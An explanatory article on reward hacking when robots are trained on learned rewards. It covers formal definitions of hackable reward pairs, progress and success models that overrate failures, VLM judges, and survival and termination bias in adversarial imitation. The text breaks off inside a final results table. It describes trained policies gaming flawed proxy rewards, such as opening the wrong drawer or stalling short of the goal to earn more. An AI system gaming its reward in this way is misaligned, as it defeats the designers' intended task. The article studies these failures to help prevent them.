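# Reward hacking in learned robot reward functions and whether task-completion signals can guard against it

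## How robots learn rewards, and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on what the designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In robotics, engineers traditionally wrote a reward formula by hand for each task. Increasingly, the reward is itself a learned program. Engineers fit it to recordings of the task or pictures of success, or build it on a large vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text or scores. Learned rewards contain errors, and a robot in training can exploit them to raise its score without doing the task. A signal of whether the task was completed is a natural guard, but how much it protects depends on where it comes from and how it is used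 in training.

### Reinforcement learning at a chest of drawers

A robot arm in front of a cabinet with three drawers is told to open the middle one. At each time step, cameras and joint sensors describe the situation (the state), and the arm makes a small movement (the action). The policy is the program that chooses the action from what the robot observes. Most policies in training are stochastic, meaning the same camera image can lead the arm to reach left one time and right the next. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task by a policy.

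After each step the reward function returns a number, and the return of a rollout is the discounted sum of those numbers, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot receives a single reward of 1 when the middle drawer opens, and γ is 0.99. Opening the drawer at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, while opening it at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the robot gets a higher return for opening it sooner. Because policies and the world both involve chance, training tries to raise the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π and called the policy's value. Only the reward specifies that the drawer should open; the algorithm runs the policy, compares the returns, and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely.

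The true reward measures what the designers want, here that the middle drawer ends up open. A reward given only on completion is called an outcome reward. Its drawback is that early in training, when the gripper can't yet find the handle, every rollout earns zero. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a terminal success signal can't show whether a given action advanced the task, did nothing, or undid earlier work. A progress reward fills that gap by estimating at every step how far the task has advanced. But an ordinary cabinet has no sensor to measure how far its drawers are open, which is why researchers are interested in learning the reward from data.

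### Where learned rewards come from

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a competent controller performing the task, usually successfully, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified degeneracy as a key issue, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. One common version describes each state by features, such as the distance from gripper to handle and the opening of each drawer, and gives every feature a weight. It looks for weights such that a policy optimizing the weighted sum accumulates the same expected discounted feature totals as the demonstrator. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), which sets out this formulation, points out that a reward of zero everywhere also explains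 the demonstrations, since every policy is optimal under it. This may not matter much for pure imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward. However, that guarantee applies only to the learned policy and doesn't cover training a different robot on the learned reward.

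Adversarial imitation trains two networks together, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns high reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The engineer repeatedly runs the policy, updates the discriminator on the new rollouts, and updates the policy against the new discriminator. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the best-known method, GAIL, as aiming to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, roughly the discounted share of time spent in each combination of state and action. The reward therefore changes throughout training, and it measures how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Opening a drawer, for example, earns reward only to the extent that it increases that resemblance.

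Success classifiers compute a reward from the result of a motion, not the motion itself. Someone collects images of the middle drawer open and not open, and trains a network to tell them apart. The network's estimated probability of success then serves as the reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots trained against visual rewards, cites work of this kind from 2018. The method is attractive because pictures of outcomes are easy to take, and nobody has to operate the arm skilfully to get them.

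Progress models are trained on many demonstration videos, with each frame labeled by its position in the video. In a video of T frames, frame t receives the label t/T, so the middle of the video counts as halfway through the task. The trained model estimates the robot's progress from a new image or from the video so far, and the reward at each step is that estimate or the change in it. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods often assume later states are closer to completion. They also argue that progress depends on history and that a single frame may not reveal it. A gripper resting on the handle of a closed drawer may be about to pull it open or may have just pushed it shut.

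VLMs used as judges need the least preparation because they are already trained on large amounts of images and text. The simplest method measures how similar the model's internal representation of the camera image is to that of the sentence "open the middle drawer". Another, TOPReward, asks the model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. RL-VLM-F has the VLM compare pairs of observations and trains a separate reward model on the results. Zhang and colleagues regard the raw scores of an unmodified model as a rough semantic prior that often needs normalizing or thresholding before it can be used as a reward. Newer systems add training on robot data. RoboReward grades a finished rollout from 1 to 5, and Robometer produces progress, success and preference estimates from one network.

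### Signals of task completion

All of these are called "reward", but their outputs mean different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods built on large pretrained models by what the output indicates, for example whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two executions is better. A task-completion signal indicates only whether the task's goal condition holds.

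In simulation, the program can check directly whether the task is complete. Luo and colleagues count their drawer task as a success when the simulator's joint state shows the middle drawer open at least 54 mm. On a physical cabinet, an engineer could fit a position sensor or a switch to the drawer slide, or a person could watch and press a button. The remaining option is a success detector, a model trained to detect completion from images or video.

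A success detector differs from the other options because it predicts completion from its training examples, while simulator state, sensors and human observers measure it. The detector is therefore another learned model with errors of its own. The one that Luo and colleagues examined fired on a larger share of rollouts that opened the wrong drawer than of successful rollouts. Measurements can also fail, for example when a switch sticks or an observer looks away, but their reliability doesn't depend on whether a training set included a particular kitchen or mistake.

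Zhang and colleagues judge that rewards requiring direct access to the task state are practical in simulators and instrumented workspaces but often unrealistic elsewhere. So where a robot could most use a direct measurement, a learned detector tends to be the convenient substitute, and calling both "the completion signal" hides this difference.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions by how they rank policies. Write J₁ for a policy's value under the first reward and J₂ for its value under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

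J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if there are no two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If two policies score equally under one reward but differently under the other, that does not make the pair hackable. In practice, one reward is the proxy, which training optimizes, and the other is the true reward.

A made-up case at the drawers shows how a reversal comes about. Suppose a learned reward scores only how a rollout ends, and two policies end their rollouts in these proportions:

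| How the rollout ends | Learned reward | True reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer open | 0.9 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Upper drawer open, middle closed | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| No drawer open | 0.1 | 0 | 60% | 10% |

Ignoring discounting, policy A has a value of 0.42 and policy B has 0.75 under the learned reward, but under the true reward A has 0.40 and B has 0.20. An optimizer that moves from A to B therefore raises the learned reward while halving the success rate. The middle row shows a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name and the requested task fails.

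The learned reward in the table isn't obviously bad, since it scores success highest and a policy that opened the middle drawer every time would come first under both rewards. The reversal happens because B has fewer empty-handed failures, which score 0.1, and more wrong-drawer failures, which score 0.8. The resulting gain outweighs what B loses by succeeding less often.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, even a more careful choice of proxy cannot rule out such reversals, except in trivial cases. Two reward functions can be unhackable over this set only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if both order all policies identically, as when one is double the other. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception.

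The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action combinations, of each combination's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. So one can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward defines a direction in which value rises. If two rewards define different directions, some step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space because their probabilities vary continuously, so a small enough step from a point inside the region, in any available direction, arrives at another policy. Taking the step that raises one value and lowers the other therefore gives two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order.

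Allowing a robot to act randomly can make an unhackable pair of reward functions hackable, as an example from the same paper shows. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 per clean room, while the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that this pair is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. If it can choose at random, one possible policy is to always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, which has an expected value of 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. A policy that cleans only the attic gets 1 under both. The first policy is better under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the pair is now hackable.

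### What the theorem leaves open

A real robot never has all stochastic policies available, but only some restrictions help. Discarding poor policies does not help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the impossibility result still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the optimum. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies, since both sets still contain a solid region. For a finite set of policies, however, any reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of just two policies, where two rewards must either agree or conflict unless one of them is indifferent.

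The result for finite policy sets guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but it gives no reason to think that the reward fitted to drawer videos is one. An infinite set without a solid region may or may not have a safe proxy, and the paper gives an example of each. If a policy network has far fewer adjustable parameters than the problem has state-action combinations, the policies it can represent probably form such a set, so the theorem doesn't settle its case. Both papers also assume finitely many states and actions, which a camera-guided arm satisfies only loosely.

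A proxy and a true reward can be hackable without hacking ever occurring. The definition requires only that they rank at least two policies in opposite order, however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. It's also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable doesn't tell anyone whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict". They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

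Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition closer to what an engineer would notice. They start from a base policy, which is the behaviour the designers had in mind or already have running. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves lower true reward than the base policy. If A in the drawer table is the base policy, the learned reward tracks success perfectly across its rollouts because A never opens the upper drawer. Anyone checking the reward on A's data would approve it, and the correlation breaks only when training reaches B.

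This version also has a drawback, because whether training counts as hacking now depends on the baseline and on what the true reward includes. Luo and colleagues report training in which successes and wrong-object failures rose together. If the true reward counts only successes, that robot improved on its starting point and did not hack its reward, but it may have done so if the true reward also counts the harm of opening the wrong drawer. Including that harm seems more sensible for a robot near people or breakable things.

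### Failing to learn, and exploiting the simulator

Reward hacking requires the learned reward to rise while the true reward stays poor or falls. Tracking the learned reward alongside measured completion helps distinguish this from a failure to learn. If a robot still can't open a drawer after a week of training and both measures have stayed flat, the optimizer never found better behaviour, which is fairly common when reward is rare. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise exclude results that are merely mediocre, as well as proxies that were never related to the goal. Terrible behaviour is the expected result of training on the exact negative of the true reward, so it doesn't count as reward hacking.

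Exploiting faults in simulated physics is a separate problem. Suppose the simulator handles contact badly, and a gripper pressed into the cabinet at an odd angle makes the middle drawer pop open. The reward is correct, since the instruction was to open that drawer, but the simulator gets the effect of the action wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem separately, keeping the reward fixed and comparing two models of how the world responds. The pair is exploitable if one policy does better than another under the first model and worse under the second. The paper proves an impossibility result parallel to that of Skalse and colleagues, and also shows how errors grow with the planning horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simple version of its bound allows reversals of up to about 100 times the largest error in the transition probabilities when γ is 0.9, and about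 10,000 times when γ is 0.99.

One of these problems needs better physics and the other needs a better reward. Measuring task completion helps only with the reward problem. A completion signal computed from simulator state will count the popped drawer as a success, and the fault will show up only when someone runs the policy on a real cabinet.

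## Why rewards learned from successful demonstrations overrate failures

The demonstrations available for training robot rewards are mostly successes, and better physics won't fix the errors this causes. People record demonstrations for robots to copy, so they have good reason to keep the clean attempts and delete the rest. A reward model trained on thousands of successes and very few failures then has to score a half-trained policy, which mostly fails.

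### Frame numbers as progress labels

The difficulty is easiest to see in progress models, because their labels come from frame numbers. In a 100-frame demonstration of opening the middle drawer, the gripper might reach the handle at frame 40 and have the drawer fully open at frame 90. Under the t/T rule, frame 40 gets the label 0.40 although the drawer hasn't moved. If the operator hesitates for 20 frames before pulling, the labels rise by 0.20 while nothing in the scene changes.

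In a successful video, the elapsed time, the distance the arm has travelled, the current image's resemblance to a typical final image, and the opening of the drawer all increase together. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's prediction and the label, and the model can achieve this by tracking any one of these quantities or a mixture of them, even though only the drawer's position describes the state of the task.

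A reward model trained only on successful demonstrations can overrate failures that resemble them. Suppose a robot is opening a drawer and its gripper slips off the handle, but the arm completes the pulling motion. Time has passed, the arm has moved, and its final pose looks about right, but the drawer is shut. The training set contains no video like this, so training never penalized the model for scoring one highly. The model may still give a low score if it happened to learn to track the drawer front, but the training labels don't require it to.

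Movements that look like setbacks are also ambiguous. A gripper sometimes has to back away from a handle to get a better grip. Liang and colleagues point out that a model measuring visual distance to a goal can score this as lost progress, while a model trained on time labels can score it as progress whether or not it helps.

### ReWiND's training objective

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, tried to fix this without asking anyone to record failures. Their model estimates progress from the video so far and a written instruction. They trained it on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus some 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

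Write R(o₁…oₜ, z) for the model's output after frames 1 to t, given instruction z. One part of the training loss is

L_progress = Σₜ [R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T]² + Σₜ [R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)]²

The first sum fits the model's scores to the time labels on a demonstration that matches the instruction. In the second sum, o′ is an unrelated video with a target of zero at every frame. This sum penalizes a model that ignores the instruction and gives every competent-looking video a rising score.

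The other part uses rewound videos. The program picks a random frame i in a demonstration, plays the video forwards up to that frame, and then plays k frames backwards:

L_rewind = Σₜ≤ᵢ [R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T]² + Σₛ≤ₖ [R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₛ, z) − (i − s)/T]²

With T = 100, i = 60 and k = 20, the targets rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The video shows the drawer sliding partly open and closing again. This last sum is the only part of the objective whose targets decrease over time. Without it, a model could fit every matched demonstration with a score that never falls. Training minimizes L_progress + L_rewind, averaged over sampled videos.

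The network needs some information about frame order, for instance to tell pulling from pushing. The usual method attaches a position code to every frame, but the model can then predict the label from the frame's position without using the image. ReWiND therefore attaches a position code only to the first frame.

Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on 17 unseen tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. For each task, they took two failed, two nearly successful and two successful rollouts from policies at various points in training, and checked whether the model ranked the three groups correctly. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 for the full model and 0.56 without the artificial setbacks created by rewinding.

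Restoring the position codes on all frames made the model's scores follow frame order more closely on successful demonstrations of unseen tasks, raising the correlation from 0.79 to 0.85. But the model got worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts, and the ranking metric fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input.

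### What artificial failures leave out

Rewound videos of successful demonstrations are poor imitations of real failures. When a successful grasp is played backwards, the gripper lowers the cup and sets it on the table, whereas a cup that slips drops, may bounce, and rolls away while the arm keeps moving. Liang and colleagues also object that real regressions unfold forwards in time. Because rewinding starts from a correct execution, it also never shows a robot opening the wrong drawer.

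The unrelated videos are too easy for a different reason. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer and the video shows a robot folding a towel, the model can assign zero reward without distinguishing the middle drawer from the others.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created harder mismatches by keeping a successful video and changing the instruction so that the same footage deserved a lower score. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. The video earns partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did handle the pepper, and no credit if the instruction is to clean the pot. A model can't fit both labels from the video alone. Language models and a VLM generated the new instructions, and a VLM check discarded examples whose score didn't fit a written rubric, which runs from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for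 a final state that meets every requirement.

The pepper-on-the-shelf example resembles a failure in which the robot puts an object in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues still distinguish the two, because in such a failure the instruction stays the same and one relation in the scene changes. The relabeled videos also show a robot doing something competently, so they include no failed attempts at the requested task.

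Lee and colleagues created another kind of failure example by cutting successful videos short at early, middle and late points while keeping the same instruction. A model can learn from these clips that an unfinished task shouldn't get a full score. But each clip shows an attempt that was going well until the video ended, so it contains no slips, spills or collisions.

For natural failures they added rollouts from RoboArena, a project in which people run policies on real robots at several sites and score the results. The finished training set had 45,072 scored examples. Removing parts of it from the training of their smaller model had these effects on the average error, measured in points on the 1–5 scale:

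| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped episodes | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Adding artificial failures to the training data greatly improved results on the benchmark as a whole but barely changed them on the real rollouts. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena alone is too narrow, because it uses a single robot platform, and that the artificial examples add breadth. That's plausible, but the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and artificial failures from the same pipeline. Although people verified the test labels, some of the gain may still come from recognizing that pipeline's particular kind of failure. All three versions also trained on RoboArena's real failures, so the comparison can't show how well a model trained on artificial failures but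 no real ones would judge real failures.

### Three reward models against human judges

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested how well reward models agree with people about real robots, using one example of each main approach. ReWiND is trained with artificial failures. GVL uses an unmodified VLM, here GPT-5, which sees the frames of a video in shuffled order and estimates how complete the task is in each. Robo-Dopamine is a VLM with additional training on progress labels.

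The human judgments came from RoboArena, where an evaluator watches several policies attempt the same task from similar starting positions and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues added up the reward model's outputs over each attempt and checked whether the attempt with the higher human score also had the higher total, as it would half the time by chance.

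The three models agreed with the human ordering on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Random guessing would score 50%, so at least one model was barely better than chance on tool use.

These figures measure disagreement in both directions, so the evidence that the models overrate failures comes from individual videos. In one, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own hardware, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifted the lid and brought it to the table but knocked it into the bowl on the way, and all three models gave high rewards. In a second video, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some over the edge, and the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising.

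Adding up the outputs may also have made the models look worse than they are when attempts differed in length. If a successful attempt earns 0.8 per step for 50 steps and a slow failure earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps, the failure's total is higher (50 versus 40), even though the model scored the success higher at each step.

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need real failures in their training data. Their experiment tests a weaker version of the idea, since they didn't retrain anything. They put examples of failure into GVL's prompt and measured the change in agreement with the human rankings:

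- Written descriptions of typical failures, summarized from the evaluators' comments, made little or no difference.
- Descriptions together with real failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks like picking and pushing, where failures tend to be obvious.
- Adding a reward for each time step of the failed video gave about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

Those videos had no step-by-step rewards, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. They also tested on the same tasks that the failure examples came from. The gains therefore show that real failures from a task can help a model judge that task, but not that a large collection of failures would make it a reliable judge of new tasks.

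Another possible explanation is that the models overrate failures because cameras don't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people reject the same behaviour without those signals. Another proposal is to collect no failures and have the model output an estimate of its uncertainty. Tian and colleagues reply that nobody can estimate a false positive rate, the share of failures that a model scores as successes, without examples of failure. This objection seems hard to get around for an engineer who has only successful demonstrations.

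### Motion, wrong destinations and lost achievements

Ranking whole attempts doesn't show what the models respond to. To find out, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies across 52 tasks and five robot types. Annotators marked when each requirement of a task was met, missed or undone, and a program converted the marks into a score that falls when the robot loses progress.

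Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialized reward models and general VLMs, on four groups of videos that isolate the cues that usually accompany success. In the first group, the robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper. In the second, it handles objects competently but doesn't follow the instruction, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. In the third, it achieves the result and later undoes it. In the fourth, the camera view hides the decisive moment.

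The first test covered 34 failures involving missing effects or broken instructions, and measured how many received a final score at or above the median for completed attempts at the same task. About half of the completed attempts reach that median by definition, so an evaluator that scores half the failures that high isn't separating the two groups at that threshold. The share of failures that reached it was 3%, or one of the 34 videos, for Flora-Rewarder, a large specialized model, and 9% for Robometer, but 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialized model.

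Scores given during an attempt were less reliable. In one video, the robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but no water reaches the plant. Claude Opus 5.5 and five other evaluators kept their scores the same or raised them afterwards.

Wrong destinations were even harder to detect. The benchmark has 54 moments when the task score falls because the robot put something in the wrong place. General VLMs that saw the whole video detected between 0% and 6% of them. VLMs that compared neighbouring frames detected 4% to 35%, but this was barely more often than they reported setbacks elsewhere. They detected drops and failed releases much more readily. Specialized models did somewhat better on wrong destinations, though none detected more than half. Unlike a drop, a gentle placement in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the viewer checks the instruction.

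Evaluators responded more clearly when a robot undid its own work. Robometer detected 55% of these reversals and one version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%, while RoboReward detected none. In one video, a robot shelving books knocks over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators for this video. Five dropped almost to zero, and two ended higher than before the shelf fell. All 66 reversals come from only seven attempts, so the percentages could easily change with more data.

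Hiding the decisive view reduced accuracy for 24 of 26 evaluators. On videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general VLMs still labelled 55% to 99% of the steps as progress when they compared neighbouring frames. The prompt allowed only progress or regress as answers, which partly explains this result. When the models scored whole videos and could repeat a score, their scores stayed nearly flat.

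The models are still useful for picking out successful attempts. Liang and colleagues kept the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores. All of the attempts selected using Robometer's scores were full successes, as were 93% of those selected using RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward grades finished episodes on five levels. This works well for selecting successes, but the levels are too coarse to follow small changes, so it misses most setbacks.

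These results look better than the near-chance accuracy on tool use in the comparison by Tian and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. RRM-Bench-1K grades how much of the task the robot completed and uses the final score. The RoboArena evaluators could also mark down clumsy or unsafe execution, and the models' scores were summed over the whole attempt.

### Why agreement with frame order proves little

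Many papers evaluate a progress model by running it on videos of successful attempts and correlating its scores with frame order. A program that outputs t/T, the fraction of the video elapsed, without using the images gets a perfect 1.000 on this test. It would also give a perfect final score to any video of a robot trying to open a drawer, whether or not the drawer opened.

Liang and colleagues included such a clock in their comparison. The last column below gives each evaluator's F1 score for detecting setbacks, which is high only if the evaluator catches most real setbacks and raises few false alarms.

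| Evaluator | Correlation with frame order | Failures scored like successes | F1 for setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | not reported | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 3% | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 6% | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 9% | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 50% | 0.272 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 72% | 0.169 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 56% | 0.182 |

VLAC-Cut, a specialized model trained partly on failures and recoveries, detects setbacks better than Flora-Rewarder or Robometer, even though its correlation is much lower. RoboReward, which isn't in the table, has a correlation of 0.807 but an F1 of only 0.072.

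A low correlation with frame order is still a bad sign. In the table, the evaluators whose scores track frame order poorly are also the ones that give success-level scores to at least half of the failures. A model that can't track progress in a successful video probably won't score a failed one correctly. But a model can get a high correlation either by recognizing progress on the task or by counting frames, and successful videos can't show which it is doing.

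Failures can, in principle, show whether an evaluator follows progress or only elapsed time. On 131 attempts that suffered a setback or ended unfinished, 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most cases. The two correlations typically differed by no more than 0.05, because time and progress mostly rise together even in these attempts.

### Describing the video before judging it

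Time labels can't fully explain why failures are overrated, because TOPReward and GVL use VLMs that were never trained on them for this purpose. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overrating to a form of confirmation bias, in which the model tends to treat the robot as doing whatever task the prompt names.

GPT-5.3 was asked to score each step of a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", but the robot was folding it. The model wrote a short program that used the amount of pixel change between consecutive frames as the reward, so any movement would have scored well.

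Describe & Assess splits the scoring of a video between a describer and an assessor. The describer describes what happens without access to the instruction. The assessor receives the instruction and the description, writes down what the scene should look like once the task is complete, and scores each step against that criterion. Without the criterion, the assessor often gave zero throughout or simply gave scores that rose in a straight line from 0 to 1.

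A describer that isn't given any information about the task may leave out the detail that matters. A preliminary step therefore uses the video and the instruction to list objects in the scene, including both relevant and irrelevant ones. This list gives the describer a little information about the task, but not which object the robot was supposed to move.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the method beat the other approaches that need no robot training and roughly matched Robometer and RoboReward on three benchmarks. With GPT-6 Astra, it came first on all three, one of which Memmel and colleagues made. The method can miss brief accidents because, to save computation, it samples only a few frames, such as eight, and fills in the scores between them. A lid that clips a bowl between two samples might never appear in the description.

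Like the tests by Tian and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, the benchmark scores recorded rollouts, so its results don't show what a policy trained on the reward would do. Training can shift a robot towards the failures that the reward overrates, as in the move from policy A to policy B at the drawers, and one overrated failure in 34 could become the usual outcome. Offline accuracy is still somewhat informative, since Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies in simulation.

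Memmel and colleagues went beyond recordings and used their scores to train real robots. On a single-arm task, where the robot learned by practising, they report a 95% improvement in success rate over competing reward models. On two tasks with a pair of arms, where the robot learned from existing data, they report improvements of 15% and 45%. In the practice task, TOPReward gave high rewards for picking up either a toy ice cream cone or a banana, so its rewards did little to steer the policy toward the right object.

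## When a reward pays more for waiting than for finishing

A reward model whose scores are all accurate could still train a robot to leave its task unfinished. Training increases the discounted sum of rewards over a whole rollout, and that sum can be higher for a robot that stops just short of the goal than for one that finishes.

### Progress paid at every step

Suppose an engineer has a flawless progress model for opening the middle drawer. It outputs 0.9 when the drawer is almost open enough and 1.0 when it is fully open. The engineer uses this number as the reward at every step and ends the episode (the current attempt) as soon as the task succeeds.

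With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that holds the drawer at 0.9 forever earns

0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.99² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90

A robot that finishes on the next step earns 1 and then nothing. A time limit reduces the advantage of waiting but doesn't remove it, since waiting for 200 steps is still worth about 78. Without a time limit, even a robot that stays at progress 0.1 earns a total that approaches 10, ten times what it would get for finishing at once.

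The model ranks every state correctly here, but waiting earns more because finishing ends the episode, after which the robot earns zero. If the engineer let the episode continue and kept giving a reward of 1 per step for an open drawer, finishing would earn 100, which is more than waiting earns. A completion bonus also works, but in this example it has to exceed 89. A bonus of 10 would have no effect, even though it is large compared with scores between 0 and 1.

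Subtracting 1 from every score reverses the incentive. Waiting at 0.9 now brings a penalty of 0.1 per step, or 10 in the limit. Finishing stops the penalty, but so does any other way of ending the episode. If a safety switch stops the robot whenever the gripper hits the cabinet, the robot loses about 1 by hitting the cabinet straight away and roughly 20 by opening the drawer steadily over 50 steps.

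### Survival and termination bias in adversarial imitation

Researchers ran into both problems with adversarial imitation, where the reward is computed from a discriminator's estimate, D, of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both rise with D, so they rank individual actions identically, but they can train opposite behaviour because the end of an episode counts as zero under both.

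Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked through an example with a start, a midpoint and a goal. The demonstrator moves from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. Another policy reaches the midpoint, goes back to the start once, and only then completes the route. The discriminator gives the backward move a reward near zero, since the demonstrator never makes it. Write r₁ for the reward for moving to the midpoint and r₂ for the reward for moving to the goal. Under the positive reward, the detour pays when

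r₁ + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂ > r₁ + γr₂, which simplifies to r₁ > r₂(1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, the detour increases the total reward if r₁ is more than about 2% of r₂. An ideal discriminator gives the move to the midpoint D = 1/2, because that move makes up half of each policy's moves. It gives the move to the goal D = 2/3, because that move makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and a quarter of the other policy's. With natural logarithms, r₁ is 0.69 and r₂ is 1.10, so r₁ is 63% of r₂ and the detour raises the total from 1.78 to 2.44.

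Retraining the discriminator corrects this far too slowly. If the policy makes k detours before finishing, the ideal reward for the final move rises to log(k + 2). Endless detours are worth about 34.5, so finishing is the better choice only when k is at least roughly 10¹⁵.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a more general condition for survival bias, their term for a reward that favors continuing over finishing. They assumed an idealized discriminator that gives a reward of R for the demonstrator's action and zero for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating indefinitely between a wrong action and a right one earns γR + γ³R + …, or γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R when γ is 0.618 or higher. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50 times R.

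The negative reward produces the opposite problem, termination bias, in which a policy can score higher by quitting early than by imitating the demonstrator perfectly. When imitation is perfect, the discriminator cannot tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is −0.69 at every step. The total for a 50-step task is then about −27. If the policy instead quits on the first step, with an action to which the discriminator assigns a 1% chance of being the demonstrator's, the total is only −4.6.

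Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a robot could learn from the sign of the reward alone. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step. Each episode ended if the robot got into a bad pose. Hopper saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score. That was better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions directly.

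The same kind of reward failed on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. The policy completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

Their remedy was to give the end of the episode a learned reward. They added an artificial state, called an absorbing state, that follows the end of every episode and repeats forever. The discriminator scores it like any other state, so the return from the last real step becomes

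r(last step) + γ r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

If the demonstrations reach the absorbing state and the policy rarely does, the discriminator gives that state a high score, which makes finishing worthwhile. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

But every ending leads to the same absorbing state, whether the robot succeeded or failed. Jena and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent faces four doors and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, touching lava ends the episode as surely as reaching the goal. These are the success rates over 60 rollouts:

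| Reward | Reach the goal, no other ending | Open the red door | Reach the goal past lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
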